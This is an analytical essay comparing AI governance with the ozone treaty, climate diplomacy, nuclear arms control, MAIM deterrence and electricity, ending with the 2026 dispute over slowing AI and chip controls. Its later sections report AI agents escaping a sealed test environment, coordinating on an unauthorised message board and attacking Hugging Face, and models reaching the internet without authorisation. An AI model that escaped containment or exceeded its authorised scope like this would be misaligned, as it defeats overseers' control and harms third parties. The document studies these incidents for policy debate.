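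The warning now rests on the loss of the forest. Brander and Taylor thought individual islanders might not have noticed it, because even at its fastest the stock would have shrunk by no more than 5% in a typical lifetime. Diamond likewise thought no one would have noticed the felling of the last small palm. The later settlement date makes these claims less convincing, since the forest would have disappeared in under five centuries rather than ten. But the case is still a reasonable warning that slow damage can go unnoticed.

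### Why the ozone treaty worked

Brander and Taylor used the ozone layer as their modern example of how such losses can stop. They argued, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, that a correct understanding of the problem, shared by everyone involved, helps most.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise to that height and break apart, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade.

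When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The negotiators relied mainly on forecasts, based on chemistry, that the ozone layer would slowly thin across the whole world. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that they had acted against an unproved danger. People often describe the treaty as a reaction to the visible hole, which probably did make the public and politicians more willing to act.

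Other conditions helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Countries that joined the treaty had to restrict trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Brander and Taylor wrote in 1998 that several major countries had refused to take part, but by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

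Violations of the ban on CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

The 1987 treaty would have failed on its own because some CFCs last 50 to 100 years in the atmosphere, so chlorine levels would have kept rising even with CFC use halved. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. A United Nations scientific panel reported in January 2023 that ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

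### A template for the climate

Governments signed a general convention on ozone in 1985 and then added a protocol with binding cuts. Diplomats who wanted a climate treaty copied this sequence, with a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto set emission targets for rich countries and none for poor ones. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising.

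In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the difference to costs and benefits. American officials had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and only $12 billion in benefits. On these figures, the United States could cut CFCs without relying on other countries to do the same, but it would have lost by joining Kyoto even if every other member had complied.

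The exact numbers are unreliable. The ozone estimate counted deaths avoided as late as 2165 and depended on the value officials placed on each life. The Kyoto estimate judged a first step by its own small effect on warming, and the Montreal Protocol would also have looked much worse without its later amendments. But the gap between the two ratios is so wide that large errors would probably not reverse the comparison. Sunstein's argument is also about what the United States stood to gain rather than what was good for the world, and a treaty can be worth having even if its most powerful member loses by it.

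The political scientist David Victor criticised the ozone template for climate policy in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). Governments could promise to cut CFCs because they could regulate a few factories, but carbon dioxide emissions depend on economic growth, fuel prices and the behaviour of millions of people, so governments can't make the same kind of promise about them. Victor thought trade agreements were a better model. A small group of important countries would begin by promising policies they could control, and others would join later.

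In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Victor and Charles Sabel argued that climate diplomats had also misunderstood the ozone treaty. The diplomats had copied its targets and timetables, but much of its success came from committees of engineers and industry specialists, who reviewed the chemicals use by use, worked out what was feasible and granted exemptions where no substitute existed yet. If they are right, the diplomats relied on a surface similarity, the treaty's legal form, and missed the process that had made it work. The precedent would still have some use, since the same method might work for steel or cement, one industry at a time.

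### Comparing AI with climate change

Some people who want international action on AI use climate change as a precedent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said the world had taken too long to respond to warming and must not delay as long with AI. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI.

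Limiting emissions and limiting AI development are structurally similar in some ways. A country that limits its emissions bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the effort to others. A country or company that slows its AI work for safety may be in the same position. In both cases, powerful companies profit from the activity a treaty would limit.

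The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who also thinks AI is dangerous, raised the strongest objection in an interview with Reuters in May 2023. He said it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but it is not at all clear what to do about AI. Climate scientists broadly agree on the cause of warming, and they work mostly in universities and public institutes with open data. AI researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, and many of the people who best understand the most powerful systems work for the companies that build them. An expert panel could help researchers find out where they agree, but it would not have settled science to report.

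AI also changes faster than environmental problems do. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete each full assessment, which is acceptable because climate change unfolds over decades. The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, and by October his team had begun publishing shorter updates because one report a year was too slow. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol. The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown roughly fourfold a year, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of tens of millions in thirteen years.

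Danger does not necessarily grow with computing power, and some harms from AI may be slow. If AI gradually pushed people out of work or filled public debate with fabricated material, governments could measure the effects, try a rule and change it, as they did with CFCs. The ozone treaty is a useful precedent for such harms, particularly its technical committees and regular revisions. It is less useful for finding a substitute, because chemical companies could sell a different coolant that did the same job, but nobody has yet shown that developers could get all the benefits of the most powerful AI systems from safer ones at a similar cost.

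The precedent is least useful for a sudden danger, especially one that allows no second try. The limit negotiators set in 1987 was wrong by a wide margin, but it did little lasting harm because ozone was thinning slowly enough for them to revise it in 1990 and 1992. A government that feared a sudden loss of control over an AI system could not plan on correcting its first limit afterwards. It could still learn from 1987 that states will sometimes act on a well-supported forecast before anyone has proved the damage, although the forecast then rested on a chemical mechanism that scientists could test in a laboratory.

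## Nuclear weapons, electricity or neither: precedents proposed for AI

People compare AI with nuclear weapons far more often than with climate change. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the bomb. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both examples come from a Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian. Other writers expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and some think no earlier technology resembles it. The choice of analogy affects policy, because a government that expects AI to be like the atomic bomb will try to control who has it, while one that expects it to be like electricity will mostly regulate how people use it.

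### A Manhattan Project and an atomic agency

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026).

The government had to pay for the original Manhattan Project because no company would have built an atomic bomb, which had no market and needed very expensive plants to make its fuel. AI doesn't have that problem, since companies already spend enormous sums on it because they expect to sell what they build. A government could add secrecy, but Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, as described by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews. He concludes that an AI project guarded just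 as closely would still leak its main ideas and have rivals close behind, so it could not safely leave its work on safety until the end.

The Manhattan Project also began as a race against Germany. In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that the Germans might be building a bomb. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the work continued, and Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. The example shows that a government can keep racing after its original reason has gone. It doesn't show that today's AI race is imaginary, since Chinese companies publish and sell capable models.

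People who want international control more often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI counterpart, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis also used the agency as a guiding example. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, modelled his proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. His proposal would allow only states with good enough regulation at home to have powerful AI chips.

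Much of the IAEA's inspection work consists of checking that none of the nuclear material a state has declared is missing. Inspectors count 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades because it depends on physics. AI Frontiers objects that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium.

Chips are the usual candidate for nuclear-style controls on AI. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and developers need vast numbers of them to train the largest models. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, so a strict limit may become loose within a few years. A finished model is also a file. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. Copying a model leaves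 the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing, as with plutonium.

Inspectors also had trouble with whatever states didn't declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until its defeat in 1991 exposed it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with an earlier case, the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the American and Soviet positions differed only on the number of inspections a year, with the United States asking for seven and the Soviet Union offering three. That summer they agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors on the spot. Training an AI model happens inside a building, so an agreement to limit it would face a similar problem.

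The nuclear precedent is a fairly good guide to counting chips and large data centres, but a poor one to tracking what people do with them. A chip agency might still be worth having, but it would have to revise its limits constantly and could do little about a model that had already spread.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected an AI Manhattan Project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They thought other states would try to stop America from building superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. They warned that a huge desert compound for the project would be visible from space and that rivals would have strong reason to attack it.

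"Superintelligence Strategy" borrows from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed itself. Under its proposed equivalent, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for superintelligence can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
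2. Rivals lose either way, so they have a strong reason to stop the project.
3. They can start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the model. If that fails, they can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply by computer, or bomb it.
4. Each state foresees this and holds back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another, because any state's bid for AI dominance would risk sabotage by its rivals. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on which responses would follow which provocations, and by building data centres far from cities.

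| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state wants to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| What it threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the project |
| When it would act | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| What keeps the balance stable | Missiles that can survive an attack | Data centres that cannot |
| What it has to detect | A launch | How close a rival is to superintelligence |

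The most troublesome difference is timing. A submarine can retaliate after its country has been destroyed, so under MAD neither side gains much by striking first. Sabotaging a rival's AI project works only until the project is finished. A government that suspects its rival is close must therefore act soon, perhaps on weak evidence, and a rival that is close has a reason to hurry and hide its progress.

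MAIM is closer to a preventive attack on a nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Foreign Affairs essay credits the raids with destroying both countries' programmes. The Syrian programme did end, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the 1981 raid had pushed Iraq into starting a secret weapons programme. If she is right, sabotage can stop a project or lead to a better hidden one.

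Another objection is that rivals could not see what they were supposed to deter. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals can learn little from the size of a data centre about how good the methods inside it are, and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. An incident in July 2026 supports his argument. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found that its agents were the likely attackers only on 20 July. A foreign government would presumably have known even less. But three days of hacking are easier to miss than a project that employs thousands of people and runs for months, and Hendrycks and his colleagues were counting on spies inside such projects.

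Sabotage could also start the spiral that Robert Jervis described. Data centres break down and training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a government that expected sabotage might retaliate for an accident. Agreed rules about responses could reduce that danger, though rivals who could agree on such rules might also be able to agree on limits.

MAIM improves on MAD in one respect, the credibility of its threat. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because it risked Armageddon. A state's threat to damage a cooling system is much easier to believe.

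Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that a rival would consider sabotage, because a small attack has little downside and the stakes, on their assumptions, are very high. This is a stronger reason to expect attacks than to expect stability. The record of MAD adds little support for expecting stability, because MAD depended on each side knowing that it could wait.

### AI as electricity

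Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this discussion starts from the wrong kind of precedent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, both of which transformed society. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to stay in control of it and its largest effects to take decades, not because they think it is unimportant.

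The argument for electricity as a precedent separates four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed, and the last is usually slow. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood wherever the work required.

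*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates the change. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and banks also have to test a system, train their staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a better model doesn't remove those tasks.

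They oppose trying to keep AI from spreading. If a few companies held all the powerful models, one failure or theft could do great damage, and everyone else would have little practice defending themselves. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening what an attacker would target, such as computer networks and the companies that make DNA to order.

The electricity precedent suits offices and factories because the need to reorganise work delays the adoption of AI, as it did with electricity. But an AI system may help an organisation redesign its work, which an electric motor could not do, and this difference could weaken the precedent. Adoption should be fastest in AI research, because AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer.

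Slow adoption also gives little protection against a danger that begins in a laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the test environment had a security flaw, and that engineers know how to fix such flaws. That answer is enough if security improves as fast as the agents do, but the history of electricity gives no evidence about whether it will.

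Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology like electricity, have stated a limit to that view. In November 2025 they published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI was a normal technology so far, but that a system able to do practically everything people do would not be one if it arrived in the near future. They therefore disagree mostly about whether and when such a system will exist, which comparisons with electricity or nuclear weapons cannot settle.

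### AI as something new

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison describe AI as unprecedented and in some ways more terrifying than nuclear weapons, but they still consult the record of how nuclear war was avoided.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. A printing press could not choose which books to print, and an atomic bomb could not choose a target. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company's managers wanted people to spend more time on the site, and its software learned that hateful posts kept them there, so it spread posts attacking the Rohingya minority, though no manager had asked it to.

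Ranking posts by how many people will click on them involves little decision-making, and the example could just as well describe a badly designed machine. Harari's book also relies on precedent. He counters the hope that more information makes people wiser by recalling that printing spread a witch-hunting manual as efficiently as it spread science. This is consistent, because a new kind of actor may still affect people through old human weaknesses.

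Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers make a modern AI model by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, not by writing the model line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue goals its makers did not intend and to kill everyone in the process. Developers can test it only while it is too weak to kill everyone, so their methods would have to work the first time on a system unlike any they had tested.

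Some writers compare AI to several earlier engineering problems. Engineers can't repair a space probe once it has left. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand opponents who search for any flaw its designers missed. They argue that AI combines all these difficulties, and that people have often failed to handle even one at a time. Using several precedents is better than relying on a single comparison because a reader can check each one separately.

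The claim about aims is harder to check. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. But developers examine their results and try to correct them, which evolution never did. Saying that nothing like this has happened before is also in tension with being nearly certain how it will end. If AI really has no precedent, history leaves much about it unknown, and that supports worry better than it supports a confident forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that most possible aims leave no room for people, so they need not know which one a system will have. That argument is about goals and power, and it has to be judged without help from history.

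### What a loose comparison can do

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Hatz replies that many of these writers use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike, and she identifies several such uses.

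Nuclear strategy offers AI policy a precise vocabulary for dangerous rivalries, as Kluth shows in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the worst result for each is that neither swerves. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better. If AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a country whose rival refuses to slow down should keep going, but if it is Chicken, the country should slow down anyway. People can use this distinction to find where they disagree without believing that AI resembles a bomb.

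Historical analogies can also serve as warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other, which suggests that an AI treaty may have to wait for something similar. A less obvious warning comes from a formal model by Stafford and colleagues, which draws on both arms races and patent races. In the model, spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner.

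Nuclear history can also widen the options that governments consider. A government that remembers the 1946 proposal for international ownership of uranium may discuss ideas for AI that would otherwise sound absurd. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that proposal for AI, while admitting that it has no modern precedent.

Hatz makes a good case that these uses are legitimate, but her review could not show that they improve policy. She selected works that drew lessons from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case. Her sample therefore shows how people who find the comparison useful apply it. Borrowed terms can also mislead. Scholars in the review mostly avoid calling competition over AI an "arms race", because AI is a general technology rather than a weapon. A name like MAIM can lead readers to expect the stability of MAD before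 anyone has checked whether the causes of that stability are present.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or industry had managed them. He finds that rules last longer when people agree on norms, that physical things are much easier to control than information, and that governments need to work with companies. He then matches kinds of AI to earlier technologies.

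| If AI | The nearest model is |
|---|---|
| Poses serious, broad risks, takes large resources, and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Poses minimal risks | The internet |
| Is easy to get but may pose great risks | Genetic engineering |

Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a precedent for AI. In the 1990s the United States still treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but anyone could copy the software, and the government eventually dropped most of the controls.

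His table makes the conditions explicit, so people can argue about facts instead of slogans. But one AI model can move from one row to another. Training it may take an enormous data centre, which suits nuclear-style monitoring, yet it may fit on a few computers once somebody publishes or steals it. Governments would need different precedents for different stages of the same system's life.

Some researchers doubt that AI danger would look like a nuclear attack. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* suggests nuclear winter as the better comparison and warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would harm people slowly and far from the explosions. The comparison fits the spread of false information or the loss of jobs better than AI agents breaking into a company's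 computers.

### The criticism of autumn 2026

By September 2026 there had been enough incidents for critics to test the nuclear comparison against them. Gibbons compared the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, with the heads of a few companies, who decide whether to release powerful models. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an illegal order, but company heads answer to investors. Gibbons concluded that oversight has to bind every company, because goodwill isn't enough.

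The checks on a president are weaker than this suggests, as Gibbons partly admits, since Congress cannot impeach a president in the minutes a nuclear decision might take. One of her own examples also complicates the contrast, because the company in it was more cautious than the elected government. Anthropic lost its contract with the Department of Defense because it held to its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts deemed unlawful.

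Gibbons is more persuasive about what the military calls "surety", the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The same precautions would cost an AI company far more than an army, because an army can lock away warheads it hopes never to use, while an AI company makes money only when people use its models widely. She suggests stricter test environments, delays before releasing more capable models and limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

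The Foreign Affairs essay argues that people who propose the nuclear order as a model for AI overrate it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade, but only nine have it today. The essay says inspections and treaties contributed less to this than people assume. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under intense American pressure. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course when they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and built it.

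The United States could threaten to withdraw protection from South Korea, but it has no similar leverage over China, and no other country has such leverage over the United States. A non-proliferation system for AI might therefore restrain countries that are behind in AI but have little effect on the leaders.

The essay adds that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models left their test environments and got unauthorised access to the internet, but the incidents did no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. The essay concludes that AI is unlike any past technology and so needs its own system of control. That doesn't quite follow, because even if a new technology needs a new combination of rules, many of the rules can be old, such as licences, inspections and accident reports.

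*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. American history in 1946 gives this argument some support. That August, while talks at the United Nations were making no progress, President Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which began operating at the start of 1947. But the same law cut Britain off from most of the secrets it had helped to discover. A country that acts first at home can make later cooperation harder if it writes the law without considering other countries.

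### How new is AI?

AI is clearly a new technology, but so was the nuclear bomb, and people found useful precedents for parts of it. Claims that AI is without precedent in other senses need more evidence.

The strongest evidence that AI is a new kind of actor comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents in a sealed environment and had given them a task its designers thought impossible. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. They divided the work and escaped the environment through a security flaw. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

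Programs have escaped before. In November 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself across several thousand computers and slowed many of them to a halt, which he apparently hadn't intended. Morris had written every step his program took, but the agents in the July attack worked out the steps themselves and organised themselves to do it.

These agents are a new kind of actor in a limited sense. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them. They were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but by means it had not allowed, and METR's account contains no evidence that they had a lasting aim of their own. They may resemble an overzealous employee more than a hostile state. The Munich analogy offers little guidance here because the agents were not bargaining with anybody.

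AI would create new causal relations if it built better AI, which then built better AI still. Nuclear weapons have never designed their successors. Computers have long helped engineers design faster computers, so the loop is old, but people have always done the central work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

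That figure needs care. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervised the work, and the company has an interest in how capable its products look. A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before. The research would then go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. At 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold gain, so the last tasks that need people matter a great deal.

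Other evidence suggests that those tasks are hard to hand over. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and models have improved since. The trend in the companies' figures is steep enough to take seriously, but it doesn't yet show that AI research can run without people.

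The incidents of 2026 give almost no information about whether AI could produce an outcome that allows no second try. In each of them, people survived, investigated and changed their methods. One would expect this if AI is a normal technology, but also if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and the systems are still too weak to do worse.

The Manhattan Project supplies one precedent for facing such a risk. In 1942 some of its physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and went ahead. They could do that because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. No theory yet lets anyone calculate what an AI system more capable than any built so far will aim at, or whether its makers could stop it.

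## "No appeasement" and the dispute over slowing AI

No theory yet predicts what a far more capable AI system would do, so one response is to slow down while researchers work on the problem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this on 12 September 2026. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day, saying America was ahead of China and should stay there. Their dispute resembles the one in the imaginary cabinet, where a minister said "This is Munich" in response to a proposal to limit a new technology.

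### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. First, companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could advance AI faster than people could learn to understand and control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

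Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would continue training models throughout. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

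Amodei had earlier called any substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. He also thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers he had in mind. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Other company heads supported Amodei in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’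 threat*, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate.

Trump told a reporter on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, according to Common Dreams, he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. The Chinese state press was just as hostile, for the opposite reason. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

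The two governments were reacting to different parts of the plan. Trump objected to slowing American companies. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on American models' output without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

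In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) distrusted the sudden agreement among rivals. He thought that once everyone is talking about an issue, rational decisions become very unlikely, and he called the decision to slow down "nonrational". But he also told readers to pay attention to what the companies' models had done in recent months, which he considered Anthropic's real reason for slowing. His suspicion is a good reason to examine the argument for a slowdown, but people can still reach a sound decision in a hurry.

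On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for legislation that included a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to help build the next. According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

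In a remark quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead, and the slowdown of a year or two that he wanted in September would use up all of it. The United States could slow down for that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down too or the American lead grew. This is why Amodei's plan for a slowdown includes restrictions on chips.

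### Selling chips to China

The Trump administration refused to slow AI development for fear of losing to China, but it had already agreed to sell China better chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip just below the best, to approved Chinese buyers. A rule in January 2026 put a 25% tariff on these chips and required them to pass through the United States for testing. By May American officials had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not shipped any. Beijing had told the companies to pause their orders and steered them towards Chinese chips, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*.

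American technology executives argued that limited chip sales to China would help keep the United States in the lead. Members of Congress worried that the country was giving up a hard-won advantage, and one technology leader compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *US-China tech race a challenge for Asean* (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators called the offer a "sophisticated Trojan horse". They feared that China would come to depend on American chips, in which case the sales would hardly be a concession.

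David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that the United States would no longer be the world's leading country if it lost the AI race, but he also wanted Nvidia to sell all except its latest chips freely to Chinese companies. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse finds these positions hard to reconcile. They are consistent only if American sales hold back China's chipmakers more than they help its AI companies.

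In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls with a 132-page rule. It required companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence to buy AI chips, because smugglers had been using some of these countries to supply China. It also made it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology and policy, discussed the rule with Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official.

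Its third part dealt with Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres, which supplied two-fifths of China's computing power for AI by ChinaTalk's estimate. Under the new rule, a large provider needed a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 800 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. McGuire thought this would hurt the companies, since training or running a frontier model takes at least thousands of chips. But the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States, so he expected them to start renting in Virginia instead.

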